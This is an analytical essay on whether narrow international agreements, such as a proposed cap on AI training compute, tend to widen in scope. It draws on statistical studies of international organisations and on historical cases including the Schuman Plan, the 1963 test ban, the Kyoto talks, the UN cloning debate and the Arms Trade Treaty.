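Researchers have a few ways to tell whether one agreement influenced another or both had the same cause. They can look for direct traces, such as copied text, staff who moved from one campaign to another, or an opponent's private admission that the earlier treaty had weakened its case. They can also compare subjects that shared the same conditions, as Rosert did with napalm and cluster munitions in a single negotiation. Interviews help too, and Borrie (2012), in *Understanding international efforts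 to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, combined them with official documents and his own observation of the talks. But participants have reasons to exaggerate, since campaigners like to say that one victory led to the next and opponents like to say that one concession forced them into others. Copied text is also limited as evidence, because it proves that drafters had read the earlier treaty but not that they would have had no treaty without it.

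Researchers have also studied successes more than failures. They often study the landmine agreement, for example, because two later agreements followed it. *Modelling norm cluster expansion* (2025), an article on UNESCO's work on cultural heritage, says that scholars have paid little attention to how groups of related norms develop. A fair test would start with a list of first agreements and count how many had successors.

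A government that refuses to join a training limit might prevent later AI agreements if the limit itself would make them more likely. But if a shared cause, such as public alarm about AI, would produce both the limit and a later agreement, the government could refuse the first and still face the second, without having helped to write either.

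## Statistical studies of treaties and international organisations

Estimating how often agreements widen requires large samples, not just famous cases such as landmines and whaling. Political scientists have built several such samples. None includes an agreement that limits AI, and most were built to study other questions, but some of the results give at least a rough idea of what is normal.

### How often do narrow organisations take on new subjects?

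The nearest thing to a base rate comes from *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019), which follows 76 international organisations year by year from 1950 to 2010 and sorts them by their founding texts. Task-specific organisations, such as the International Whaling Commission, have texts that spell out their purpose fairly completely, while general-purpose organisations, such as the African Union or the European Union, have open-ended ones. A clause in the EU's treaties even lets its governments take up problems not foreseen in the treaties, if they agree unanimously.

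Hooghe and colleagues then counted how many of 25 policy fields, such as trade, health or energy, each organisation was responsible for in each year.

| | Task-specific | General-purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations | 44 | 32 |
| New policy fields per year | 0.022 | 0.185 |
| New policy fields from founding to 2010 | about 1 | 6.2 |
| New member states per year | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Median number of members | 110 | 10 |
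| Organisations that admit members without unanimity | 31 | 4 |

At these rates, a task-specific organisation takes on a new field about once in 45 years, and a general-purpose one about once in five. These figures suggest a probability of widening for the earlier worked example of joining an agreement, which lacked one. If new fields arrive at random at the average rate, a task-specific organisation has about a 10% chance of adding at least one within five years and a 20% chance within ten. For a general-purpose organisation, the chances are 60% and 84%. In the example, the state that could not leave should join only if the chance of widening was below 1/6. The chance reaches that level after about eight years at the task-specific rate and about one year at the general-purpose rate.

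A treaty that caps training runs at a stated number of FLOP looks task-specific, so these figures are reassuring for a government that fears scope creep. A treaty to "manage the risks of AI" would look less task-specific.

Narrow bodies keep to their subject but admit new members four times as fast as general-purpose ones, and most of them do so by majority vote. In the International Whaling Commission, governments with no whaling fleets joined and outvoted the whaling states. A party to a narrow AI agreement may therefore need to bargain as hard over who can join as over the definition of training.

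Hooghe and colleagues decline to treat an organisation's contract as the cause of its list of policy fields, because governments choose the wording with the consequences in mind. States that want a limited arrangement write a limited text, and might have kept the arrangement limited under a looser one, so it would be a mistake to conclude that narrow wording keeps an organisation narrow.

In an online appendix to the book, Hooghe and colleagues use 3,203 yearly observations to try to separate the influence of the founding text from that of other factors, including what they call community, an index of how far the members share a religion, a culture, a region, a type of government and a legal tradition. In a model that includes both, along with wealth, membership and other controls, an open-ended text is still associated with about 0.11 extra policy fields a year, or one more every nine years.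 But in an alternative model designed for counts, only community remains statistically significant. The United States and China share almost none of the traits in that index. On this evidence, an agreement between them would be slow to take on new subjects even if its text were open-ended.

The measure is also very coarse. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu 2026) reuses the same 25 fields and lists them. "Environment and climate" is a single field, so a body that moved from protecting ozone to slowing global warming would show no change. An AI agreement would also show no change if it lowered its threshold from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, or extended its rules from training to inference. It might gain a field if it began to restrict research, and should gain one if it took on unemployment. The low rate for task-specific bodies is therefore evidence about new purposes, but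 provides very little evidence about stricter thresholds or expansion into neighbouring activities. Those are the changes that measurements of algorithmic progress give most reason to expect.

Hooghe and colleagues also allow an exception, expecting a task-specific organisation to broaden its work if the problem itself spreads into new areas. For most of the 44 organisations, the problem apparently didn't spread. The exception fits AI rather well, because under a training cap the problem would spread each time developers found a way to get the same capability from distillation or longer reasoning.

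### Powers that rarely come back

An organisation can also gain power over the subjects it already covers. *Discovering cooperation* (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2022) scores 41 regional organisations from 1950 to 2019 on how much authority governments had delegated to secretariats, courts and other independent bodies. The scale runs from zero, where governments keep full control, to one, where they have none. Among the 20 organisations that existed throughout 1975 to 2019, the average score rose from 0.14 to 0.29.

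Reversals were rare. The score fell in only 22 of 1,888 year-to-year comparisons, and only two organisations ended with a lower score than they started with. A government that gives a technical body the power to set compute thresholds should not count on negotiating that power back.

Lenz and colleagues attribute much of the difference between organisations to their founding texts. NAFTA, the 1994 free trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, had a closed purpose. It went through one reform in about thirty years, and its delegated powers hardly changed. Mercosur, a South American trade bloc from the same period with an open-ended purpose, changed its institutions eight times and delegated more each time. Delegation has grown more slowly since about 2010. Lenz and colleagues expect voters to push back once they notice an organisation's authority, especially in democracies.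 An AI treaty would probably attract such attention from the start.

The sample consists of neighbouring states, so it is a poor match for an agreement between two distant rivals. The study also measures formal powers but not what governments fear those powers will be used for.

### Practice can widen under a fixed mandate

The studies so far rely on treaties, statutes and other formal documents. Liu, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, argues in an unreviewed working paper that these documents miss most changes in scope. Measured by them, the scope of the World Health Organization and UNESCO has barely changed for decades. Liu instead looked at hiring by such organisations, reasoning that a job advertisement describes work that somebody will actually do.

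The dataset has 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. Liu sorted 3,106 of them into policy fields by hand and trained a language model to sort the others. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspectorate that people most often propose as a model for overseeing AI, only about 60% of the work advertised concerned energy. The rest covered subjects such as health, the environment and agriculture, including the use of nuclear techniques to develop new seeds.

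Liu then tested whether organisations took up AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The comparison group was 24 bodies with no obvious connection to the subject, such as an African bureau for livestock. Among the other organisations outside the field, the response depended on whether the leading member, which Liu defined as the one with the largest economy, had begun to talk more about AI in its UN speeches. If it had, the share of advertised work that concerned AI and telecommunications rose by about 24 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Otherwise there was no clear change.

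Liu combined the two subjects because few advertisements were about AI itself, so much of the increase was probably ordinary telecommunications work. Liu also classed the United States and China as uninterested in global AI governance, although both had mentioned AI in their speeches. This classification depends on Liu's judgement of what they meant, and a different judgement would put some organisations in different groups.

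The range of work an organisation does in practice can shrink as well as grow. In the year after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, US-led development organisations cut their advertised work on climate by about 26 percentage points relative to others. Across all US-led organisations, the fall was about 9 points and was not statistically significant.

A leading state can also object to how its own organisation has changed. American officials under both Joe Biden and Trump complained that the International Monetary Fund had drifted into climate policy. A former senior IMF official told Liu that the Fund had kept the same mandate but changed its view of which subjects were important enough to the wider economy to fall under it. The meaning of "dangerous AI activities" in the MIRI draft could expand in the same way, without an amendment.

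Most of this expansion would not be scope creep in the sense used here, because an inspectorate that hires agronomists places no new duty on its members. The hiring would matter mainly by making a later duty cheaper to adopt, as the cameras did in Volokh's example. It is hard to judge from Liu's results whether the staff of an AI agency would branch out in this way, because the results assume one leading state for each organisation. Staff who answered to both Washington and Beijing might find few subjects that pleased both.

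### How common are exits and escapes?

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has coded the terms of more than 200 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, sampled at random from the UN's treaty collection. About 70% have a withdrawal clause, but only 19% have an escape clause, which lets a party suspend an obligation for a time without leaving. Most agreements in the sample do not create an intergovernmental body, so the organisations that Hooghe and colleagues studied come from a minority of agreements.

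Koremenos attributes these choices to the kind of uncertainty that states face. If they don't know how the benefits of a deal will turn out, a fixed term allows them to renegotiate once they do. If they fear an occasional shock, such as a sudden surge of imports, an escape clause lets them suspend their obligations until it passes. She argues that states are less likely to break agreements that allow for uncertainty. More states also tend to ratify treaties with escape clauses and other flexible terms.

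A training limit involves great uncertainty of the first kind, since nobody knows which country gains more from a pause or how quickly a given threshold will lose its effect. By her reasoning, states should want a fixed term or scheduled renegotiation. Finke proposes much the same, but the MIRI draft has no end date and no scheduled renegotiation. An escape clause suits AI badly because a country that suspends a training limit for a year will have a new model by the end of it, whereas a country can restore a tariff promise after a year's suspension with little lasting damage.

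The 70% figure means that an exit clause is a normal request, so a government that insists on one is not showing bad faith. The figure doesn't show whether a state could leave without serious loss, because it counts clauses that require a state to give up its chips as well as clauses that require only written notice.

Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, identifies a further weakness of this research, including her own. Scholars who focus on the details of formal texts may overlook what negotiators deliberately leave out. For example, two governments could agree informally not to propose limits on inference for ten years, and anyone coding the treaty would record no protection against widening.

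### Do stricter obligations keep states out?

Many scholars of treaties believe that governments have to choose between depth and participation, because demanding agreements attract few members. If they are right, a narrow AI agreement would lose members each time it became stricter, and some states might not join for fear that it would become stricter later.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether deeper treaties attract fewer members, using more than 200 global environmental treaties. They measured several aspects of depth separately, because a treaty can be precise without having inspectors, or the reverse. Participation was lower in treaties with more specific obligations, but not in those with monitoring or enforcement provisions. Financial or technical assistance raised participation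 substantially, and procedures for settling disputes tended to raise it too. They concluded that governments need not always weaken a treaty to get more countries to join.

Specific wording is a cautious government's best protection against an obligation that later grows, but it is also the one kind of depth that seemed to deter states. The effect is not very robust, however. Another analysis of a similar number of environmental treaties since 1950 found it small and statistically insignificant.

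The results on monitoring are encouraging for an AI agreement that depends on inspection, but they probably overstate its prospects. Monitoring under an environmental treaty often means a government reporting its own emissions or fish catches. Accepting a foreign inspector in a data centre that also does military work is a much larger concession, and no environmental treaty requires it.

Spilker and Koubi, who also worked on the 2013 study, reached a less encouraging conclusion when they looked at individual countries' decisions. Their data cover 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. Countries were less likely to ratify treaties with "hard" legal features, which they define to include dispute settlement procedures, a feature the 2013 study found helpful. The findings therefore depend partly on whether researchers group a treaty's features or examine them separately.

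The same study also found that countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority ratified less often. In the United States, a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and the nuclear test ban treaty fell far short of that in 1999. An AI agreement that needs fresh ratification for every extension would face this requirement each time.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, used a mathematical model of bargaining instead of data. He showed that the trade-off between broad membership and deep cooperation comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. For a wide class of problems, the trade-off disappears if each member may adopt its own.

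Suppose that state A wants to ban training above 10^24 FLOP, B prefers a limit of 10^25 and C will accept nothing below 10^26. A and B can bring C into a shared limit only by raising it to 10^26. With separate limits, C can join at 10^26 while A and B keep theirs. C's promise is weak, but it is more than A and B had before, and they give up nothing to get it. The hot countries that got later deadlines for HFCs joined in roughly this way.

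Separate limits would also reduce the fear of scope creep, because C's limit would change only when C agreed. They work well when every country's restraint helps a little, as with pollution, but badly when one country's lack of restraint can spoil the result for everybody. If A believes that a single run at 10^25 could end in catastrophe, C's membership with a limit of 10^26 helps A little, and A's own developers may move to C. Gilligan's solution therefore suits an agreement to slow AI down much better than one to prevent superintelligence.

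The order of agreements may also affect their depth. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that a large group making its first trade agreement has too many conflicting preferences to agree on deep commitments, but that follow-up agreements should not have this problem. By analogy, a first AI treaty among a hundred states would probably be shallow, but later additions to it might be deeper. If so, a state that joined because the first treaty required so little would have misjudged what it was joining.

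### How much do later treaties copy?

Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, examined preferential trade agreements, which give countries better access to each other's markets. According to a later version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), at least a hundred agreements took 80% or more of their contents from a single earlier treaty, and many took 95% or more. Important chapters were often copied word for word.

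The governments that copied most were those with few lawyers and negotiators, which relied on existing templates, and powerful states, which reused the same text to spread the rules they preferred. *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements* (Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, 2019) likewise describes a mixture of recycled language and provisions written for the particular agreement in a sample of 348 trade agreements.

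If AI agreements follow this pattern, the first one will have more influence than its membership suggests. Later agreements, including any that the drafters' allies sign without the expertise to question the terms, would reuse its definition of training and its method of counting FLOP. The United States, for example, could attach the same clauses to a series of chip supply deals. Each new party would consent, so this would be agreed widening, at least in form.

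Treaties can also bring in outside rules by reference. *Connecting regimes* (Elsig, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that trade agreements increasingly refer to norms and treaties in related fields, and studies the links to intellectual property. A trade agreement that referred to "the threshold in force" under an AI treaty would change whenever that threshold did. A vote in the body that sets the threshold could then affect the trade obligations of a government that had never joined that body.

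Koremenos maintains that negotiators do not simply copy withdrawal clauses from one treaty to the next, because the terms vary systematically with the problem each treaty addresses. Copying between institutions is also limited. *Institutional pioneers in world politics* finds that other regional organisations followed the EU in delegating more power only if their own founding texts were open-ended. Organisations with a clearly defined purpose seem not to have been influenced by the EU's example.

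The trade figures also describe copying between agreements on the same subject with similar purposes. They are good evidence that a second limit on AI training would resemble the first, but almost no evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons would resemble it.

### The treaties that nobody signed

All the treaty samples here leave out agreements that governments were too afraid to conclude, so they understate the effect of this fear. An invented example shows how large the error could be. Negotiators propose 100 narrow agreements. Fifty look safe and have a 5% chance of widening against some party's wishes, while the other 50 look risky and have a 50% chance. States sign all the safe ones but only ten of the risky ones. On average, 7.5 of the 60 signed agreements would widen, a rate of 12.5%. If states had signed all 100, the rate would have been 27.5%.

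The rate of widening among the sixty signed agreements was low partly because governments that feared widening had refused the agreements most likely to widen. A researcher who saw only those sixty would wrongly conclude that the fear was exaggerated. In practice, governments also protect themselves in the agreements they do sign by insisting on a closed purpose or a veto, which also lowers the rate that Hooghe and colleagues observed among task-specific bodies.

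The studies of participation have a related problem. Drafters who want many members leave out terms that would drive states away. If they include strong monitoring only where states have signalled that they will accept it, monitoring will appear harmless in a comparison of finished treaties, even if it would have ended many of the negotiations in which it was proposed. Exit clauses, by contrast, can look more harmful than they are. States ask for them when they expect trouble, so treaties with exit clauses may lose more members than treaties without them, and researchers may wrongly attribute those losses to the clauses.

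The samples of organisations are also filtered. The dataset that Lenz and colleagues use includes only bodies that have at least 30 permanent staff and meet certain other criteria. It therefore leaves out agreements that stayed so narrow that they never needed an office, which makes widening look more common than it is. It is impossible to tell from the published figures which of these errors is larger.

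The invented example also assumed that governments could tell risky proposals from safe ones. Governments may have misjudged many proposals, and nobody can check whether an agreement that was never signed would have widened. To find out how often fear of widening stopped a treaty, researchers would have to start from a list of proposals, including abandoned ones, and look up each government's reasons for refusing.

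## Diplomatic records: how states reasoned about joining or declining

Cabinet minutes, hearings and negotiating histories can sometimes explain why proposals failed, which signed treaties can't. In each of the five cases below, somebody objected that a limited commitment would lead to a larger one, or that its limits would legitimise whatever it left out. The cases are well known because these objections mattered, so they don't show how common such objections are. They are more useful for learning exactly what governments feared and what reassured them.

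### Britain and the coal and steel plan, 1950

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and Germany put their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, whose decisions would bind both countries and any others that joined. The European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* reproduces his text, in which he called the plan "one limited but decisive point" and also "a first step in the federation of Europe". The British therefore knew that its supporters hoped it would grow.

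The historian Alan Milward describes London's reaction to the Schuman Plan as "vivid, angry and alarmed". Few people had seen the plan coming. US Secretary of State Dean Acheson passed on a report that Jean Monnet's group had drafted it within a few weeks and discussed it with only a few French ministers (*Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*, 1950).

France wanted each government to declare, before any talks, that pooling coal and steel under a binding authority was one of its immediate aims. It also wanted governments to ratify a treaty on the general principles before they worked out a practical scheme. Britain offered to attend on the understanding that it hoped to join but could not yet promise to. France refused, and asked for an answer by 8 p.m. on 2 June.

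That day a committee of senior British officials sent ministers a secret report, reproduced in CVCE's online archive of European history as *Report by Committee of Officials* (2012). The officials found the economic arguments inconclusive and wrote that "the main issues are really political", pointing to Schuman's phrase about federation. They said British policy was to make no irrevocable commitment to Europe "unless we could measure the extent and effects of the commitment". They did not rule out giving up some sovereignty, but they wanted to know how much before agreeing to the principle.

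The Cabinet met that afternoon and took their advice. The minutes, in CVCE's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet on the refusal to participate* (2012), record that ministers thought no British government could accept the principle without knowing what it meant for key industries, exports and jobs. Some suspected that France wanted to avoid new defence commitments or was counting on American support. Ministers also considered joining the talks with reservations, as some other governments had, but concluded that walking out later would harm relations with France more than staying away.

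The public statement of 3 June, reprinted by the Académie d'Amiens, concentrated on procedure. Britain would neither accept nor reject the principles in advance, and it considered a detailed discussion essential before any treaty. But Milward finds that by mid-July ministers and officials had already agreed to seek association with whatever organisation emerged, rather than membership. The six founding members did not sign their treaty until the following April. If the government made up its mind before the details existed, a lack of detail can't have been its whole objection.

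The officials were right about where the plan would lead. The coal and steel community was the first of the institutions that became the European Union. Members agreed to each major extension by ratifying a new treaty, and they could refuse, as the French parliament did in 1954 when it rejected a plan for a European army. Britain had no such veto because it had stayed out, and when it joined in 1973, it had to accept rules that the six founding members had written without it.

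### The test ban in the US Senate, 1963

The treaty that President Kennedy sent to the Senate in 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It protected the United States unusually well against unwanted expansion of its scope, since no amendment could take effect without American ratification and any party could leave on three months' notice. Senators and generals still worried, mostly about how the treaty would affect American politics and American judgement of the Soviet Union.

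Some opponents of the Limited Test Ban Treaty claimed that it was a first step towards control by the United Nations. In the debate reprinted in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Senator Vance Hartke put this claim to William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright replied that the treaty had nothing to do with UN control and was "in no way a disarmament treaty". But Kennedy had told the public on 26 July that it was "an important first step", according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Kennedy was speaking to people who hoped the treaty would lead further, while Fulbright was speaking to people who feared it would. Anyone who distrusted the treaty could therefore quote Kennedy to dispute Fulbright's assurance.

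The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also wondered about Soviet motives. Their chairman, Taylor (1963), sent the secretary of state a list of political questions in *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*. One was "Why do the Russians want this treaty now?" Moscow had rejected similar offers since 1959, including the text that the United States and Britain put forward in August 1962, and the Chiefs became suspicious when it accepted one.

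The Chiefs told the Senate that their most serious reservation was the danger of euphoria in the West, which might make Americans and their allies less willing to keep paying for defence. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers, opposed the treaty outright. According to a senator whom Time quoted after the secret hearing, Power doubted that the United States "can or would maintain" its nuclear superiority under the treaty. The word "would" reflects his fear that his own country would choose to do less.

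The administration answered with four safeguards, which the Chiefs had made a condition of their support. The United States would run an active programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improve its detection of Soviet cheating. Kennedy confirmed these promises in a letter to the Senate's leaders. *Time* judged the administration's case convincing but noted that some senators still had doubts. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Itemlive's *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone* (2013) credits the result partly to the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, who had opposed the treaty before speaking for it on the Senate floor.

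The treaty did not lead to disarmament. The National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents, concludes that it made nuclear arms development easier by making underground tests routine. Seven years after the treaty, The New York Review of Books complained that talks on limiting strategic weapons could have started in 1963 but had not. The safeguards were partly responsible, because they reassured the Chiefs by committing the government in advance to the activities that a wider agreement would have restricted.

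### Voluntary targets at Kyoto, 1997

The 1992 UN climate convention lists the industrial countries in an annex and gives them more commitments than it gives others. In 1995 its parties agreed in Berlin to negotiate emission targets for these countries and to introduce no new commitments for developing ones. The chair of the talks, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela of Argentina, nevertheless drafted an article that would let a developing country volunteer for a target.

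Depledge (2000), in *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol*, a history written for the UN climate secretariat, explains Estrada's reasoning. Developing countries could already volunteer under the convention, but only by aiming to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, which made no sense for most of them. Estrada's article allowed a different date and level. He reviewed Depledge's text, so she probably presents his side as well as anyone could.

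No country would have had to use the article, and its critics paid more attention to other proposals in the same talks. The United States wanted the parties to adopt, by about 2005, binding emission obligations for every country and a mechanism that would automatically apply progressively stricter ones. Estrada thought this too controversial to discuss and kept it off the agenda. On 5 December, New Zealand proposed a milder version at the Kyoto conference. Binding limits for all but the least developed countries would be settled by 2002. They would apply after 2014, and only if the industrial countries had met their own targets. Forty-six delegations spoke. The spokesman for the G-77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, finished with the single word "no", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks.

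The small island states had themselves proposed a form of voluntary commitment well before Kyoto. Their chairman, Ambassador Slade of Samoa, explained that they had done so before anyone raised the plans to move countries into the binding group, and that others had used the proposal in ways the islands never intended.

Some governments were already treating the voluntary article as a condition. When Turkey wanted its name taken off the list of industrial countries, the European Union and Australia answered that it should first show willingness to accept obligations under the new article. The EU also suggested the article for Mexico, South Korea and other new members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Mexico and South Korea both objected. A country that heard these exchanges could reasonably doubt that it would be free to decide whether to volunteer.

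Estrada had also proposed listing countries' targets in an "attachment" that would change automatically when a new country accepted a target, so that volunteers could avoid the slow process of amending the treaty. Delegates feared that their own commitments might change without their explicit consent, and they replaced the attachment with an ordinary annex.

The voluntary article came to a decision before dawn on 11 December. Depledge counts 14 speakers broadly against it and 13 broadly in favour, one of whom, Slade, spoke for 36 countries. China argued that a voluntary target would still fix a level of emissions and would endanger the status of any developing country that accepted it. Uganda said that voluntary commitments would not be voluntary years from now. Supporters offered several assurances:

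- Argentina proposed a ban on discrimination against developing countries that did not volunteer.
- The United States proposed to add that a target could allow emissions to grow and should not hold back development.
- Mexico wanted volunteers to have full access to emissions trading and no liability to fines.

Estrada ruled that it was too late for amendments, found no consensus and deleted the article. According to the Bulletin, this was partly the result of tactics. India and China had opened a long fight over emissions trading earlier that night, which exhausted the article's supporters.

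Yet the same conference agreed on the Clean Development Mechanism, under which rich countries pay for projects that cut emissions in developing countries and count the cuts towards their own targets. Developing countries choose whether to take part, and none has to accept a national emissions limit.

In July 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without new commitments for developing countries in the same period. The Los Angeles Times (1997) quoted Senator Robert Byrd, who had led that effort, as saying that the Kyoto result did not meet the Senate's standard. A few voluntary targets from developing countries would hardly have met it either, so the American delegates would have had to keep asking for binding ones to get a treaty the Senate could accept.

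Pressure on developing countries continued after Estrada's article was deleted, as Uganda had said it would. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires them to prepare and report their own climate targets every five years, though they have no binding duty to meet them. But this wider obligation came through a new treaty that each country separately accepted, and nobody can tell whether Estrada's article would have brought it about sooner.

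### Human cloning, 2001 to 2005

In the talks on human cloning, the states that objected to a narrow agreement wanted a wider one and feared that the narrow one would hinder it. In 2001, France and Germany proposed that the UN negotiate a ban on reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Almost every government condemned the practice. The General Assembly agreed without a vote to start work, and a quick treaty looked possible.

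Governments disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo and destroy it to obtain stem cells. Britain allowed it under licence. The United States, Costa Rica, the Holy See and others wanted to ban it along with reproductive cloning. France and Germany suggested dealing first with reproductive cloning, which everyone opposed. The American delegation answered that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would in effect authorise creating human embryos for destruction. It also argued that once laboratories were full of cloned embryos, nobody could reliably stop someone from implanting one.

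Belgium later offered a compromise. Every party would have to ban reproductive cloning, and would have to ban research cloning, place a moratorium on it or regulate it. A country could still ban both at home, but the compromise did not address the objection of governments that did not want other countries to be free to allow research cloning.

In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the talks on human cloning for two years. The full Assembly later cut the delay to one year. The talks ended in March 2005 with a non-binding declaration that called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". It passed 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it because the words about human life could be read as a call for a total ban, and said its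 research would continue.

The fear that a narrow ban would legitimise research cloning was never tested. Germany offers some evidence against it, since German law also banned research cloning and the government saw no contradiction in proposing a narrower treaty. Rosert's finding that restrictions on napalm may have made cluster bombs look more acceptable offers some support for it. Holding out for a total ban did not stop the research. Scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and no worldwide treaty prohibits cloning of either kind.

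### The Arms Trade Treaty and American gun owners

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 regulates the international trade in conventional weapons, from tanks to pistols. Before a government approves an export, it must assess the risk that the buyer will use the weapons to commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The preamble reaffirms each state's right to regulate weapons "exclusively within its territory" under its own constitution.

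The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest American gun owners' group, did not trust this disclaimer and wanted civilian firearms left out of the treaty altogether. The drafters refused, because the rifles and pistols that civilians own are often much the same as those used in civil wars. Gun groups also objected to Article 12, which requires governments to keep records of their arms exports and encourages them to record imports and details such as the end users. They saw this as the beginning of an international gun register. Recording end users is optional, but gun groups were pointing to a specific mechanism, the same one that worried Volokh about registers in general.

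The United States cast the only vote against starting work on the treaty in 2006. President Obama's government changed this position in 2009 on condition that the negotiating conference decide by consensus, which gave it a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria used that rule to block the final text. Five days later the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, so it had no reason to complain, but the consensus rule would not have protected a government that had relied on it to stop the treaty.

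Ten days before that vote, the Senate had voted 53 to 46 for a budget amendment against joining the treaty. The United States signed the treaty in September 2013 but never ratified it. In April 2019 President Trump told the NRA's annual meeting that he was withdrawing the American signature. His administration also argued, correctly, that the treaty would soon be open to amendment, but under Article 20 an amendment binds only the parties that accept it.

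The treaty does not require parties to restrict gun ownership at home, and the parties have not added such a requirement. Because the United States stayed out, American gun owners can still claim that joining would have led to restrictions, and the treaty's supporters can still deny it.

### What the doubters distrusted

In four of these cases, the law already protected governments that had doubts. Extending the coal and steel community to other subjects would take a new treaty, the United States could veto changes to the test ban, Estrada's article was optional, and amendments to the Arms Trade Treaty bind only the states that accept them. But governments worried about pressure after they joined, from allies, their own voters or negotiators at the next conference. This is a serious limitation of the treaty clauses that lawyers recommend against scope creep, because a veto protects a government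 from other states' votes but not from a shift in public opinion at home.

States that distrusted a proposer usually did so because of something the proposer had written. For the British, it was Schuman's sentence about federation, and for the developing countries, it was the American proposal for binding targets on everyone. Advocates who publish their next steps are more honest than those who hide them, but they also give opponents their best evidence against the first step.

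Procedure mattered because a bad one seemed to confirm that the proposer had bad motives. British ministers resented having about a day to accept a principle that France would define later. One peer told the House of Lords that he would welcome Britain's entry into free discussions but would rather Britain stayed out than pretended to accept a formula (Hansard, 1950). Britain's refusal would have been harder to defend if France had been willing to negotiate first, though on Milward's evidence Britain might well have refused anyway.

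Domestic opponents shaped the American decisions most, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. British ministers also cited their duty to Parliament. A government member quoted in Hansard's *Schuman Plan* argued that Labour had promised not to surrender sovereignty in principle without consulting Parliament and the people. Foreign negotiators can do little about such opposition except offer terms that a government can show its critics.

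The cloning talks, by contrast, show that a narrow agreement is not always the cautious choice. A narrow text reassures governments that fear a wide one, but it can lose the support of those that care most about what it omits.

### Which assurances won consent

| Assurance | The fear it was meant to answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal and steel: the plan would not prejudge who owned the industries | Interference with nationalised industry | Britain stayed out |
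| Test ban: tests underground, strong laboratories, readiness to resume | Americans lowering their guard | Senate consent |
| Kyoto: room for growth, no discrimination, no fines | Voluntary targets becoming binding | Article deleted |
| Kyoto: separate consent to each project and no national limit | The same | Developing countries accepted |
| Cloning: each state free to ban more | Approval of research cloning elsewhere | No treaty |
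| Arms trade: a preamble on domestic control | Gun control at home | Signed by one president, unsigned by another, never ratified |

Two of these assurances clearly worked. The test ban safeguards were steps the United States could take whatever the Soviet Union did, and Congress could check each year whether it was taking them. The Clean Development Mechanism left out the national target that developing countries feared.

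The assurances that failed either addressed the wrong fear or required trusting the other side's word. Schuman's promise about ownership mattered to a Labour government that had nationalised coal and was about to nationalise steel, but its officials were more worried about federation. At Kyoto, the amendments would have made volunteering safer, but they would not have stopped anyone from asking for binding targets at the next conference. They also came at the last minute, when the chair would no longer accept changes. A firm promise not to reopen the subject for ten years might have done more, though the American delegation could hardly have made one while the Senate was demanding the opposite.

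Safeguards that help win ratification of one treaty can also fail to do so for a later one. President Clinton offered safeguards similar to those of 1963 with the complete test ban in the 1990s, but the Senate rejected the treaty. The 1963 safeguards had included underground tests, which the new treaty would have ended.

The 1963 case suggests that a government with doubts about a training limit might be reassured by a domestic programme it controls, such as funding for permitted AI research or the ability to resume large training runs quickly if the agreement collapses. But as in 1963, keeping its largest data centres ready to resume training would make rivals nervous and build up an interest group against any wider agreement.

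### Sincere fears and convenient ones

A government that dislikes an agreement for another reason may say it fears the agreement will expand, because this sounds better than admitting that it wants to keep testing bombs or selling oil. Negotiators need to know whether the fear is sincere, because assurances that the agreement will stay narrow can help only if it is.

Britain's private papers show that its public reason was real but incomplete. Ministers objected to signing in advance both in secret and in public, but the public statement said little about officials' more basic concern, that the plan would draw Britain into a European federation. The Chiefs' private questions about Soviet motives also fit with their public caution. But private papers have their own bias, because officials write them to persuade colleagues, and they usually become available decades too late to help a negotiator.

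A quicker way to test a state's objection is to remove the clause it fears and see whether it joins. The American position on guns passed this test at a 2001 UN conference on illegal small arms. The United States said that it would not accept limits on civilian gun ownership or on supplying arms to groups other than governments. African delegations reluctantly gave up both limits, and the United States joined the consensus on the rest of the programme. The programme was not legally binding, so joining committed the United States to less than ratifying a treaty would have, but its response still matched its specific objection. The Arms Trade Treaty did not provide the same test, because it kept civilian firearms in the text and disclaimed any effect on domestic law.

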